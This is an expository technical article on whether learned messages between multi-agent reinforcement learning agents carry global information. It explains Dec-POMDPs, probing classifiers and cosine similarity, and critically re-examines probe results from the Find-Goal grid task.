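# Do learned messages between agents carry global information? Probes, similarity measures and their limits

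## Partial views, learned messages and what "global information" can mean

Emergent communication is the study of artificial agents that learn to communicate using signals nobody designed. In a typical experiment, several agents, each with its own neural network, work on a common task in a simulated world. Each agent observes only a small part of that world, called its egocentric view, which is often a few grid squares around it. At every time step it can send the others a message, which is a short vector of numbers or a string of symbols. The messages start out as noise. Training adjusts the networks so that the team earns more reward, and if messages help, their content comes to depend on what the senders observe.

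An observer can't easily tell which facts learned messages come to depend on. The same vector could mean that the sender has found the goal, that the goal is to the sender's left, or that the goal is in the north-east corner of the map, and a team might do well with any of these. Some researchers have concluded that their agents' messages carry global information, meaning facts about the whole environment and not only the sender's surroundings. Whether an experiment supports that conclusion depends on what information each agent had.

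### The formal setting

The standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define it as a many-agent version of the problem of acting on incomplete information. In the notation most communication papers use, its parts are:

- a set of states S, where a state s describes everything about the world at one moment, including where each agent stands and where the goal is;
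- for each agent i, an observation function Ωᵢ that turns the state into what that agent observes, oᵢ = Ωᵢ(s);
- for each agent, a set of actions, which together make up a joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ);
- a transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the world moves to state s′ after joint action a in state s;
- a reward function R(s, a) that pays every agent the same amount;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

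Each agent follows a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to its actions based on its own past observations and actions. The team aims to maximise the expected discounted sum of rewards, but no agent receives the state s itself. Bernstein and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve such problems in general, even with two agents and a fixed number of steps. In practice, researchers accept the policies that training produces, which may not be optimal.

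Communication adds one more function. Lo, Foerster and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning*, have each agent compute its message from its current observation, and they count the messages that arrived from the previous step as part of that observation. Written out separately, this gives

mᵢ(t) = Ψᵢ( oᵢ(t), m₋ᵢ(t−1) )

where m₋ᵢ stands for the messages of everyone except agent i, and Ψᵢ is the agent's protocol. The policy reads the messages too. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) writes it as πᵢ(aᵢ | τᵢ, m₋ᵢ), with τᵢ for the agent's own history. The one-step delay is common but not universal. *Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth* (2026) uses it as well, and sets all messages to zero at the start of an episode.

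Messages do not appear in the transition function, so they can affect the world only through the actions of the agents that receive them. In *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021) call this "cheap talk", a term from economics.

### How messages come to mean something

Messages don't affect the environment directly, so nothing fixes their meaning in advance. Their meaning has to come from a match between what the sender produces and how the receiver responds. An untrained sender already produces slightly different vectors for different views. If a receiver happens to turn left on one of those vectors, and the goal happens to be on the left when the sender produces it, reward goes up and training strengthens both habits. But neither habit raises reward without the other. Lin and colleagues report that agents trained independently often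 fail to use the channel at all.

Researchers have several ways around this. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2022) describes two early ones. In RIAL, sending a message is an action that the agent learns by trial and error, using reward. In DIAL, the error signal passes back from the receiver through the message to the sender's network, so the sender's weights change in the direction that would have improved the receiver's behaviour. Lin and colleagues instead train each agent to compress its own view into a message from which a decoder can rebuild that view (autoencoding). Lo and colleagues train messages from nearby moments of the same episode to resemble one another and to differ from messages in other episodes (contrastive learning). Autoencoding favours a faithful copy of the agent's own view, while reward favours only the information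 that partners act on.

We cannot tell what a team's messages mean from how well the team performs. Cope and McBurney (2025), in *Decoding Communications with Partial Information*, imagine a speaker guiding a listener across a grid of 25 tiles. One speaker uses four messages, one per compass direction, such as "Go Up!". Another uses 25, one per tile, such as "Go to tile 9!". Both can bring the listener to the goal by an equally short route, so the team's reward is the same. But relabelling the symbols cannot turn one protocol into the other, because four messages cannot be matched one to one with 25. Only the tile protocol names a place in the grid's fixed coordinates.

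### Reading messages: probes and similarity measures

A probe is a small classifier or regressor that a researcher trains after the agents have finished learning. The researcher runs the agents for many episodes and records each message alongside the fact of interest, such as which of five regions contains the goal. The researcher then trains the probe on part of these recordings to predict the fact from the message, and reports its score on the held-out part. The simplest probe is linear. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives its form as ŷ = g(Wx + b), where x would be the message in this case, W and b are learned numbers, and g converts Wx + b into a prediction. A nonlinear probe adds one or more hidden layers between the message and the prediction.

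A probe's raw score means little without something to compare it to. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, makes this point with an example score of 87.8. The first comparison is chance level, the score a probe would reach if messages carried nothing about the fact. With five equally common regions, chance level is 20%. If the goal is in one region in 60% of the recordings, a probe that always names that region scores 60% without using the messages. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) corrects for this with (acc − maj)/(1 − maj), where acc is the probe's held-out accuracy and maj is the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. An accuracy of 80% becomes 0.75 when the five regions are equally common and 0.5 when one region accounts for 60% of the recordings.

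Comparing against an untrained network is a stricter test, since even random features preserve much of their input. *CoLA* (Kashyap, Zong and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with pairs of simulated robot arms that exchange 64-number messages while handing over a box. A linear probe recovered the box's position from the sender's messages almost perfectly, with R² (the share of variance explained) of 1.000 and 0.985 for the two coordinates. It did about as well, at 0.999 and 0.982, when the message encoder was still at its random starting weights, so the messages carry the position even without training.

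Probes also don't show whether agents use the information found in their messages. Belinkov's review describes this as a main limitation of the method, since a probe shows a correlation between a representation and a property that the network may never use. Showing that agents use the information requires an intervention, such as replacing the messages with zeros or noise and checking whether behaviour changes.

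Similarity measures need no trained classifier. The usual one is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24 and both vectors have length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. Doubling v doesn't change the similarity, because it depends only on direction. Replacing v with (−4, 3) reduces it to 0. Researchers use this measure to test whether two agents send similar messages for the same observation, or whether messages about goals that are farther apart are less similar.

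Cosine similarity depends partly on how a network scales each dimension. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved that for some linear models, training leaves the scale of each dimension free, so equally good solutions give different cosines. The same thing can happen to messages. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have similarity 0. Dividing the second number by ten in every message turns them into (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), with similarity 0.98, but a receiver whose first layer multiplies that number by ten would behave exactly as before. The proof covers only linear models trained with one of the two objectives in the paper, though Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar problems or worse. The chance level also depends on the range of a network's outputs. If they all lie between 0 and 1, no two messages can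 have a negative cosine, and unrelated messages will score well above zero.

### Three things "global" can mean

Papers describe messages as carrying information that is global, or that no single agent observes, and the phrase covers three different situations.

In the first case, which I will call conversion, the sender observes where the goal is relative to itself, and its message gives the goal's absolute location. For example, an agent at column 7, row 4 that observes a goal one square to its left can work out that the goal is at column 6, row 4, but only if it knows its own position. Lo and colleagues test for conversion by using a probe to predict, from the messages of agents that observe only a three-by-three patch, which region of the map contains the goal.

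In other cases, called transfer, the sender has the whole fact and the receiver lacks it, so the message only has to pass it on. In one *CoLA* task, a box carries a coloured marker that faces the first arm, and the second arm must put the box on the tray of the same colour. The marker appears in the first arm's camera at every control step and in the second arm's at fewer than 5% of steps. A linear probe identified the colour from the sender's internal features every time. A probe on the sender's messages was right 73.3% of the time, with the recordings split by episode and a majority vote taken over each episode. The untrained encoder scored 33.3%, which is chance for three colours.

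Most of that gap depends on the vote. On single messages, the probe scored 44.2% with the trained encoder and 39.7% with the untrained one. The receiving arm has no such vote, since its policy reads only the current message. Still, when it placed the box on a tray, it chose the right one 85.7% of the time, compared with 26.4% for a baseline in which the arms had independent policies and sent no messages. Its nonlinear decoder probably extracts more from a message than a linear probe does, or the messages encode the colour most clearly when the arm is choosing a tray.

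In the remaining case, pooling, the fact is spread over several agents and none of them has all of it. One example is whether a team of robots forms a single connected network. Bernstein and colleagues use another in their hardness proof, where each of two agents learns the position of one tile and the reward depends on how the two positions relate, for instance on whether the tiles adjoin. Neither agent observes that relation. Bernstein and colleagues also single out the special case in which all the agents' observations together determine the state, so the team has every fact about the world even if no single agent does. In the general model, part of the state can stay hidden from all the agents.

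Anyone reporting a probe result therefore has to state which situation it tests. If a probe can read the marker's colour from a message, that is good evidence of transfer, but it is no evidence that the sender can convert coordinates. Reading a correct absolute location from a message doesn't show pooling if the sender could have worked out the location alone.

### What a message cannot carry

One constraint applies to all three. The mutual information I(T; X) between a fact T and some data X is the average amount, in bits, by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about T. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, apply to probes a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, which says that for any function f

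I(T; f(X)) ≤ I(T; X)

Processing can lose information about the world but cannot create it. An agent's message is f(X), where f is the protocol and X is everything that enters it: the current view, memory, messages already received, and the agent's own coordinates if the designers supply them. The message cannot carry more information about the world than those inputs do. Training does not remove this limit. The trained weights can store regularities, such as that goals tend to lie near walls, but they are the same in every episode and hold no information about where the goal is in the current one.

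Suppose an agent stands in the middle of an empty room, 11 squares by 11, with a three-by-three view and no memory, coordinates or incoming messages. It sees the goal immediately to its left and no walls. It would see the same thing from any of the 81 squares that do not touch a wall, so the goal could be in any of 81 places, and no protocol, however well trained, can narrow that down. The view does limit the goal to columns 1 to 9, because the agent is to the right of it and away from the right-hand wall. If the 81 squares are equally likely, a probe that always answers "left half" (columns 1 to 5) is correct five times in nine, about 56%, compared with five times in eleven, about 45%, for a goal placed at random in the room. A probe can therefore beat chance on a question about absolute position even when the message is purely egocentric.

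Any input beyond the current view changes what an agent can work out. If it has its own coordinates, it can compute the goal's location exactly. With memory, it can count its steps since it last touched a wall, and it might learn its position from a partner's message. But an input can inform the agent's messages only if it reaches the part of the network that produces them. In Lin and colleagues' design, that part receives only the current image, while the recurrent memory feeds the agent's actions. An agent might therefore act on a remembered wall that its messages cannot reflect. The trained modules in *CoLA* are similarly limited to passing on what a frozen, pretrained vision network has encoded. The speaker in Cope and McBurney's basic task observes the goal but not the listener, so it could learn to name tile 9, but it would also need to know where the listener is to say "Go Up!"

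This limit also determines when messages can carry facts that depend on pooled observations. *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (2026) treats what an agent knows at each step as a subset of the team's joint history, and sharing enlarges that subset. Suppose two agents each observe a separate fair coin toss, and the fact in question is whether the results match. Either toss alone carries zero bits about that, so neither agent's first message can reveal it. After one exchange, either agent's second message can. A probe that receives both first messages together would also get the answer right, but the probe, rather than the agents, would have combined the results.

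The inequality concerns how much information is present, not how easy it is to extract. An agent that has its own coordinates and observes the goal already holds the goal's absolute location in its inputs. Converting to absolute coordinates adds no information, but it puts the location in a form that a simple receiver or probe can read. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) makes the general point that processing can make data more useful in practice even though it can never add information. So a small probe may well score higher on messages than on the raw views behind them without violating the inequality. Low scores are harder to interpret. Pimentel and colleagues show that a probe's performance gives only a lower bound on the mutual information, so a low score may only mean that the probe is too weak.

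A high probe score can be checked against the limit. Suppose a probe correctly predicts the goal's region 90% of the time from the messages of an agent whose inputs seem consistent with almost any position in an empty room. Either those inputs contained more information than they seemed to, perhaps from a wall at the edge of the view or a partner's earlier message, or the probe is using something in the recordings other than what the message conveys about the goal.

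## Find-Goal: reading the goal's location from messages

In the experiment that bears most directly on absolute location, Lo and colleagues used a probe to predict from a single message which of five regions contained the goal. The probe was right 91% of the time for agents that learned their messages with a contrastive loss, and 68% to 78% for agents that learned to communicate in other ways. Chance was 20%. The meaning of these scores depends on how the agents learned their messages and on which messages the probe received.

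### The task

Lin and colleagues designed the task, Find-Goal, for an earlier experiment. It takes place on a 15-by-15 grid. At the start of each episode, the environment puts a green goal tile and 25 obstacles on random squares, then three agents on random empty squares. At every step, each agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays still. The episode ends once all three agents have reached the goal, or after 512 steps.

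In the original version, agents observe a seven-by-seven patch, which is 49 of the grid's 225 squares. Lo and colleagues reduced this to three by three, or 9 squares, to make the task harder. An agent then sees the goal only when the goal is at most one square away, including diagonally.

Lo and colleagues give each agent a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and another 5 when all three have reached it, with a penalty of 0.01 per step. They also discount rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. If all three agents arrive together at step 50, the 6 points are worth 6 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 3.6 to each of them at the start of the episode, ignoring the step penalty. If they arrive at step 100, that falls to about 2.2. An agent that has found the goal therefore gains if its partners get there sooner. Agents can also find the goal by searching, without any messages, so both groups of researchers measure success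 by episode length.

### Messages as compressed views

In Lin and colleagues' design, a network turns the agent's view o into a list of features φ(o), and an encoder compresses these into a message of ten bits, which allows 1,024 different messages. A decoder then produces a reconstruction φ̂(o) from the message alone. Training lowers the squared difference between the two:

‖φ(o) − φ̂(o)‖²

Every agent trains its own encoder and decoder on its own views. Reward trains only the part of the agent that reads incoming messages and chooses actions. Because the encoders develop separately, two agents may use different messages for the same thing, and a receiver has to learn what each partner's messages mean.

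Teams that communicated this way needed an average of 103.5 steps to finish a Find-Goal episode, compared with 169.0 for teams without communication. Agents that learned their messages from reward did no better than silent ones, at 184.8 steps. Adding training terms that encourage agents to send varied messages and respond to them reduced this to 158.0. Lin and colleagues also tested teams whose agents sent the whole internal state of their policy network. Those teams needed 111.1 steps, so ten bits were about as useful as a much larger message.

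Some evidence also suggests that receivers used the messages. Lin and colleagues tracked the randomness of the last-arriving agent's choices over 256 episodes. Its choices became much less random as soon as the first agent reached the goal. Agents trained without autoencoding showed no such change. The last agent was probably responding to its partners' messages, but it could have learned from them that someone had found the goal, where the goal was, or both.

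To find out what messages contained, Lin and colleagues looked for clusters among them in a different task, RedBlueDoors, where two agents must open a red door before a blue one. They took about 4,096 messages from ten episodes, placed them on a plane with t-SNE, which keeps similar items close together, and grouped them with DBSCAN, which finds dense patches of points. One cluster contained messages sent when neither agent had a door in view, and another contained messages sent when the red door was open. They showed no such clusters for Find-Goal, so their results on that task establish that the messages help, but not what information about the goal they carry.

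Autoencoding favours a faithful copy of the sender's view, so nothing in the training encourages messages to give absolute locations. "Two squares to my left" is of little use to a partner across the grid unless that partner knows where the sender is. The goal's location in grid coordinates would be more useful, because the partner would need to know only its own position. Lo and colleagues wanted a training method that would favour this kind of shared information.

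### The contrastive loss

Contrastive learning comes from work on images. A researcher alters one photograph in two ways, for example by cropping it differently, and trains a network to give both versions similar vectors while giving other photographs different ones. The network can do this well only if its vectors reflect something that survives the alterations, such as what the photograph shows. Lo and colleagues apply this idea to agents in a method they call Communication Alignment Contrastive Learning (CACL). They treat the agents' separate views as incomplete versions of one environment state, and train messages about the same state to be similar.

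The loss trains each message to be similar to its positives and different from its negatives. For a message m sent at step t, the positives are all other messages from the same episode, by any agent, within five steps of t. With three agents and 11 time steps, from t − 5 to t + 5, this window contains 33 messages. Excluding m leaves 32 positives, 10 from the same agent and 22 from its partners. The negatives are messages from other episodes.

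Lo and colleagues first scale every message to length 1, so that the dot product of two messages equals their cosine similarity. They then divide the similarity by a temperature η = 0.1 and take the exponential. For one message, the loss is

ℓ(m) = −(1/|H|) Σₕ log [ exp(m · h/η) / Σₖ exp(m · k/η) ]

where h runs over the set H of positives and k runs over every message in the batch except m. The fraction can be read as the probability of picking the positive h out of all those messages, if more similar messages are more likely picks. The loss is low when m is much more similar to its positives than to everything else.

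Suppose the batch contains only three other messages. One is a positive with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to m, and the other two are negatives from different episodes, with similarities of 0.5 and 0.4. The exponentials are e⁹ ≈ 8,103, e⁵ ≈ 148 and e⁴ ≈ 55. The fraction is 8,103/8,306 ≈ 0.976, and the loss is about 0.02. If the positive had a similarity of 0.5 and the first negative had 0.9, the fraction would fall to about 0.018 and the loss would rise to about 4.0. The difference is this large because the temperature is low. With η = 1, the original fraction would be only 0.44.

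The agent's total loss adds this to the ordinary reinforcement learning loss:

L = L_RL + κ L_CACL, with κ = 0.5

Reward trains the policy but not the message head, the part of the network that produces messages. The contrastive term trains only the message head. Each agent applies this term to the messages it has sent and received, and no agent passes error signals to another. The content of a message therefore doesn't depend directly on whether it helped anyone find the goal. Reward influences messages indirectly, by shaping how agents move and so what they see.

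Lo and colleagues describe this loss as maximising the mutual information between messages from the same episode, which would lead messages to encode the state of the world. If two agents in opposite corners of the grid each described only their own patch, such as an obstacle on the left for one and empty floor for the other, nothing would show that their messages came from the same episode. To show that, the messages have to reflect something that both agents' inputs depend on and that differs between episodes. The goal's location is a natural candidate because it is the same for all three agents, stays fixed throughout the episode and changes at random in the next one. Lo and colleagues contrast this with autoencoding, where an agent can learn only to encode its own observation.

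The argument has some gaps. Messages can also lower the loss by encoding things other than the goal's location. Ten of the 32 positives come from the sender itself, so encoding anything that changes slowly as an agent moves will help too. Lo and colleagues describe the negatives as coming from other episodes, but the sum in the denominator also includes messages from the same episode that are more than five steps away. These concern the same goal, yet the loss falls when they become less similar to m. It also falls when messages from two different episodes become less similar, even if the goal is in the same place in both.

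An earlier version of the method, described in *Learning to Ground Decentralized Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (Lo and Sengupta, 2022), had no window and counted every message from an episode as a positive for every other. In Find-Goal, that version would have favoured the goal's location more directly, since the goal doesn't move during an episode. But Lo and Sengupta tested it only on a pursuit task with moving prey and on a traffic junction, where the state keeps changing. Lo and colleagues later chose the five-step window by trying different sizes on the pursuit task, and used the same size for Find-Goal.

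Later researchers have built on both kinds of message learning. *SCALE-COMM* (Abouelyazid and Hammad, 2026) uses a contrastive loss across agents for warehouse robots. Abouelyazid and Hammad add several terms to this loss because they think existing contrastive methods cannot preserve what messages mean across new tasks. Methods that compute messages from the current observation alone lack memory, so agents in *Dreamer-CPC* (Takayama, Yoshida and Taniguchi, 2026) compute them from a learned summary of past observations and actions. Lo and colleagues had also tried feeding the agent's recurrent memory into the message head, but found that learning was more stable when the head used only the encoded observation.

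### Performance on the task

Lo and colleagues compared five kinds of agent with the same basic architecture. One kind did not communicate. The other four sent messages of four numbers, each between 0 and 1, and learned to communicate through DIAL, positive listening, autoencoding or the contrastive loss. Positive listening adds a training term that favours acting differently when messages arrive than when zeros replace them. All five kinds trained on Find-Goal for 40 million steps, with six random seeds per method.

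The contrastive agents learned fastest and finished episodes fastest. Agents without communication were slowest, and the other three methods were in between. Lo and colleagues report these results as curves without giving final episode lengths, but they state that the contrastive method's advantage was larger on Find-Goal than on the other two tasks. In the pursuit task, contrastive agents caught both prey in 66.7% of runs, compared with 51.7% for autoencoding and 48.3% for agents without communication, with standard deviations of 7 to 8 points.

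They also trained the contrastive messages on reward by adding DIAL, but this made little difference on Find-Goal. They suggest that the messages may already have contained what partners needed, or that the two training signals may interfere with each other. Interference fits the results on the other tasks better, because the combination generally did worse there.

### Clusters of messages

To examine what the contrastive messages contained, Lo and colleagues first clustered messages from ten evaluation episodes of Find-Goal, using the same method as Lin and colleagues, and looked at the observations behind each cluster. One cluster came from agents with the goal in view, another from agents with a partner in view, and two more from agents that could see neither. Messages in the same cluster could come from different agents and episodes, which suggests that the agents had at least partly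 converged on one protocol.

Lo and colleagues conclude that the messages compress "meaningful, global state information". The clusters give only limited support for this. Whether the goal or a partner is in view is a fact about the sender's own nine squares. Sending that fact to a partner elsewhere is an example of transfer, but none of the clusters they label corresponds to a place on the map.

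### The two probes

The probes test for location more directly. Lo and colleagues recorded messages from 30 evaluation episodes for each method and trained classifiers for two questions:

- **Goal visibility:** was the goal in the sender's view when it sent the message? The chance level is 50%.
- **Goal location:** was the goal in the top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right or middle of the grid? The chance level is 20%.

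Lo and colleagues used equal numbers of messages from each class, and the same number for every method. They trained on a random 70% of the messages and tested on the other 30%, so messages from one episode could end up in both sets. Their main probe was a two-layer fully connected network. They chose it because agents use the same kind of network to read one another's messages, so a receiver could in principle learn to extract whatever the probe can. They then repeated both tests with a one-layer, linear probe.

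| Probe accuracy | DIAL | Positive listening | Autoencoding | Contrastive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location, two layers | 68.15% | 78.31% | 76.14% | 91.28% |
| Location, one layer | 52.29% | 53.65% | 48.16% | 79.18% |
| Visibility, two layers | 99.45% | 98.87% | 99.75% | 97.75% |
| Visibility, one layer | 94.21% | 96.93% | 96.27% | 87.65% |

The two-layer probe got the goal's location wrong about 9% of the time with contrastive messages and about 22% of the time with messages from the positive listening agents, the next best. That 13-point gap is large compared with the reported standard deviations of 1.7 and 2.4 points. With the one-layer probe, the gap grew to more than 25 points. So the contrastive messages contain more information about the goal's region, and more of it is in a form that a simple receiver could use.

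Even so, removing a layer from the probe lowered its score on the contrastive messages by 12 points. If two of the four numbers in a message rose with the goal's column and row, a linear probe should separate the four corners and the middle fairly well. The contrastive messages probably encode location in a less orderly way.

The visibility results go in the opposite direction. With two layers, every method scored nearly 98% or more. With one layer, the contrastive messages scored 87.65%, while the others scored 94% to 97%. This makes sense because the contrastive loss falls as the agents' messages become more similar, even when only one of the three agents can see the goal, so it discourages messages from depending on who can see it. An autoencoder has to preserve the contents of the view, and the goal tile is one of the more important things in it.

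### What the location score supports

Lo and colleagues take the location test as evidence that contrastive training gives agents "a more global understanding of location". The experiment supports them in several ways. All four methods used the same message length, architecture and probe, so none of these explains the gap. The contrastive messages also weren't just richer in every respect, since they did better on the goal's location, which is the same for all agents, but worse on its visibility, which is private to the sender. One would expect this pattern if the loss works as Lo and colleagues intended.

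Lo and colleagues suggest that the content of the messages also explains how well the teams did. An agent that learns the goal's region can head towards it, while one that learns only that someone has found the goal knows to change its search but not where to go. This would explain why the contrastive teams finished sooner than teams with other kinds of message, which still did better than silent teams.

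That explanation is plausible, but the difference between the methods is one of degree. Probes also identified the goal's region from the other three kinds of agent's messages 68% to 78% of the time, so those messages contained much more than whether someone had found the goal. The match between probe scores and speed rests on only four methods, which also differ in other ways. Lo and colleagues did not, for example, alter the location information in a message and check whether the receiver went somewhere else.

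The sample of messages further limits the conclusion, because Lo and colleagues ran the location test only on messages from agents that had the goal in view. With a three-by-three view, each of those agents was on the goal's square or right next to it. Only the receivers were far from the goal. Except near a boundary between regions, the sender was in the same region as the goal, so the probe could be right almost every time by predicting the sender's region.

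The test therefore concerns conversion and does not show that agents pool what they know, or that an agent far from the goal passes on what a partner has told it. Suppose one agent finds the goal in the top left and sends a message to a second agent in the bottom right. The second agent's next message might also depend on the goal's region, but the location probe never received such messages.

It would still be notable if these agents had learned conversion, because conversion requires knowing roughly where the sender is, and Lo and colleagues mention no coordinates among the agents' inputs.

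## Find-Goal re-examined: what else could produce the probe score

The location probe received messages only from agents that could see the goal, so a message that revealed roughly where its sender was would also reveal the goal's region. An agent with a three-by-three view might learn its position from nearby walls, coordinates the environment supplies, or its partners' messages. Even if messages did not reveal the sender's position, the probe could score well by recognising which episode a message came from. Lo and colleagues do not test these possibilities against one another. The estimates below are a new analysis of their published design and depend on simplifying assumptions.

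### Walls and the direction of approach

Walls are the only fixed landmarks in Find-Goal. A border of wall probably fills the outer ring of the 15-by-15 grid, since Lo and colleagues place goals at coordinates from [1, 1] to [13, 13] in another test. The obstacle count also supports this. Lo and colleagues give an obstacle density of 0.15, which would mean about 34 obstacles on all 225 squares but about 25 on the 169 inner squares, and Lin and colleagues report 25.

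Of the 169 open squares, 48 touch the border, and an agent with a three-by-three view can see the border only from those. Obstacles may look like pieces of wall, but three in a row along one side of the view would be rare (0.15³, or about 0.3%), so an agent could usually tell the border from obstacles.

To estimate what a message could reveal from walls alone, suppose that the middle region is the central five-by-five block and that the four corner regions share the remaining 144 squares, 36 each. (The paper doesn't give the boundaries.) Suppose also that the sender is on the goal's square. Each corner region then has three kinds of square:

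- one corner square, where two walls identify the region;
- 11 squares along the border, where one wall leaves two regions possible;
- 24 squares with no wall in view.

The test used equal numbers of messages from each region, so the best answer for a message with no wall in view is "middle". This gets every middle message right. In each corner region, the probe gets about 7 squares in 36 right, namely the corner square and just over half of the border squares. The expected score is

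1/5 × 1 + 4/5 × 7/36 ≈ 0.36

Changing the middle block to three by three or seven by seven moves the score only to 34% or 39%, respectively. If senders are equally likely to be on any square from which they can see the goal, fewer of them touch the border and the score is about 31%.

The way agents move adds another cue. Most of the grid lies to the right of a goal in the left half, so an agent that starts on a random square will usually approach from the right and first see the goal on its left. For goals in columns 1 to 6, on average 79% of the other columns are to the right. If every sender saw the goal at a diagonal and the probe guessed only from the goal's direction, the probe would identify about 63% of corner goals (0.79²) and no middle ones, or 50% overall. The cue disappears once the agent reaches the goal.

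So purely egocentric messages might score between a third and a half, and that range is a better baseline than the 20% chance level. All four training methods scored well above that range, the lowest at 68%. Unless the agents spent their time in unusually informative places, something other than walls and direction contributed to every score.

### The agent's own coordinates

If the environment supplied each agent's position, a network could easily learn to convert the goal's location, and messages could then reveal the goal's region in any episode.

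Neither paper lists coordinates among the inputs. However, Lin and colleagues adapted Find-Goal from MarlGrid, a software package for multi-agent grid worlds, and related packages make positions easy to add. The documentation for marl-minigrid's *GridAgentInterface* lists an `observe_position` setting that includes an agent's position in its observations. In EnvPool's *MarlGrid*, a reimplementation, agents receive only an image of their surroundings by default, and the software returns positions separately.

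Other researchers do supply coordinates in a very similar task. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning for Navigation via Structured State Abstraction* (Abdel-Aziz, Elbamby and colleagues, 2023) also uses a 15-by-15 grid with obstacles and a green goal. Its agents see an eight-by-eight patch and know their own locations. This shows that supplying coordinates is a natural choice, but it is not evidence about the agents that Lo and colleagues trained.

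It is therefore unclear whether the agents received coordinates as input. Lin and colleagues have released their environment code, so other researchers can check its settings, but Lo and colleagues may have changed them, as they did the size of the view. If the agents did have coordinates, the probe score would still show that their messages carry absolute location, but this would be much less surprising. The differences between methods would then mainly show how well each one preserved an input that every agent had.

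### Partners' messages

An agent that doesn't know where it is might learn its location from its partners. For example, one agent might see the goal and the left wall, while another sees the goal from the other side and no wall. If the second agent's message drew on the first agent's, the second message could reveal that the goal is near the left wall. Such pooling would support the strongest reading of "global information".

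It is unclear whether the network allows this. In Lo and colleagues' formal definition, the inputs to an agent's outgoing message include the messages it receives. But they also describe separate encoders for observations and incoming messages, and a message head that works directly from the observation encoding, "as in Lin et al." In that earlier design, incoming messages are used only to choose the agent's actions. If Lo and colleagues followed it in this respect, no partner's message could affect what an agent sent, and pooling could not explain the score.

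Even if the message head did receive partners' messages, combining current views would help only in part of the grid. Together, the views from the goal's square and the eight squares around it cover a five-by-five block. This block includes part of the border only when the goal is within two squares of the border, as it is in 88 of the 169 possible squares. In the other 81, no agent that can see the goal can also see a wall. Under the same assumptions as before, a message that combined all nine views would identify the region only about half the time.

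To do better, agents would have to use messages as a kind of memory. An agent could report touching the top wall, a partner could repeat this in its own messages, and both could update it as they moved. A message of four continuous numbers can hold this information, but the agents would have to track their movements through a channel that carries only one exchange per step. The published results don't show them doing this.

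### Episode leakage

Episode leakage happens when a probe scores well because its training and test messages come from the same episodes. The goal and obstacles stay in place throughout an episode, so the 30 episodes in the test contain at most 30 goal squares, each with one arrangement of obstacles. An agent can see each goal from at most nine squares. Ignoring partners that pass through the view, all the messages in the location test therefore come from at most 270 different views.

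Lo and colleagues do not say whether their random split kept each episode's messages together. If they split messages individually, with 70% for training and 30% for testing, almost every test message had other messages from its episode in the training set. For an episode with five messages, the chance that all five landed in the test set is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. An agent that stayed still for two steps might also have sent the same message twice, with one copy in each set.

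The probe could then learn rules that hold only for one episode. If the goal in one episode was in the top left, with an obstacle above it and another to its right, the probe could learn to predict "top left" whenever a message reflected that pattern. This rule would work on test messages from the same episode but would be useless in a new one. Because the environment places obstacles at random, the pattern around a goal is unrelated to its region across all possible episodes, and a receiver that met the pattern in a new episode would learn nothing from it about where to go.

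To estimate how much memorisation could raise a score, suppose that each region contains six of the 30 goals, that every sender is on the goal's square, and that its message preserves everything in view. About 27% of views away from the border would show no obstacles and so look identical. Another 38% would show one obstacle, in any of eight places, and different episodes would sometimes share these views too. Most of the remaining views would be unique to one episode. A probe that memorised the most common region for each view would be right roughly three-quarters of the time, including the help it got from seeing walls.

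This is close to the 76% that autoencoded messages scored. The match may be a coincidence, since four numbers may not preserve the whole view and the assumptions are crude. But leakage alone could produce scores of this size, even if the messages carried almost no usable information about the goal's region.

The probe scored 91% on the contrastive messages, which is harder to reach this way. One possible explanation is that a few episodes supplied most of the messages. If one agent reached the goal early and kept sending messages while it waited for a lost partner, that episode would contribute far more than one in which all three agents arrived together. If ten episodes supplied nearly all the messages, the same calculation would give around 85%. Lo and colleagues equalised the number of messages per region, which does not equalise the number per episode.

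### Why contrastive training might favour leakage

The contrastive loss could make the problem worse, because it trains agents to make messages from different episodes differ. Messages that reveal only the goal's region can't fully do this when episodes share a region. Suppose a batch has ten episodes, two for each region. Each message is then as similar to messages from the other episode in its region as to those from its own episode. This roughly doubles the sum in the denominator of the loss, which adds about log 2, or 0.69, to the loss for each message. Messages that also identified the episode would avoid this increase.

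Local obstacles could help identify the episode. An agent moves at most one square per step, so its successive views overlap, and its messages over the next few steps count as positives. Agents that gather at the goal also see many of the same obstacles. The loss therefore rewards messages that encode the layout around the goal, which is the part of the grid that the location test sampled.

The autoencoding result counts against this explanation. An autoencoder has to reconstruct the view, so it should preserve obstacle patterns at least as well as a contrastive loss does. If those patterns were the main source of the probe's score, autoencoding should have scored about as high as contrastive training, but it scored 15 points lower.

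The one-layer results support the same conclusion. A linear probe that sorts four-number messages into five regions has only 25 adjustable weights and must separate the regions with flat boundaries. If each of 30 episodes had its own arbitrary code, such a probe would be unlikely to classify 79% of the messages correctly, the score it reached with contrastive messages. It could do so if episodes with goals in the same region had similar codes, but then the messages would encode the region. This argument is weaker if only a few episodes supplied most of the messages, because ten arbitrary codes are much easier to separate than 30.

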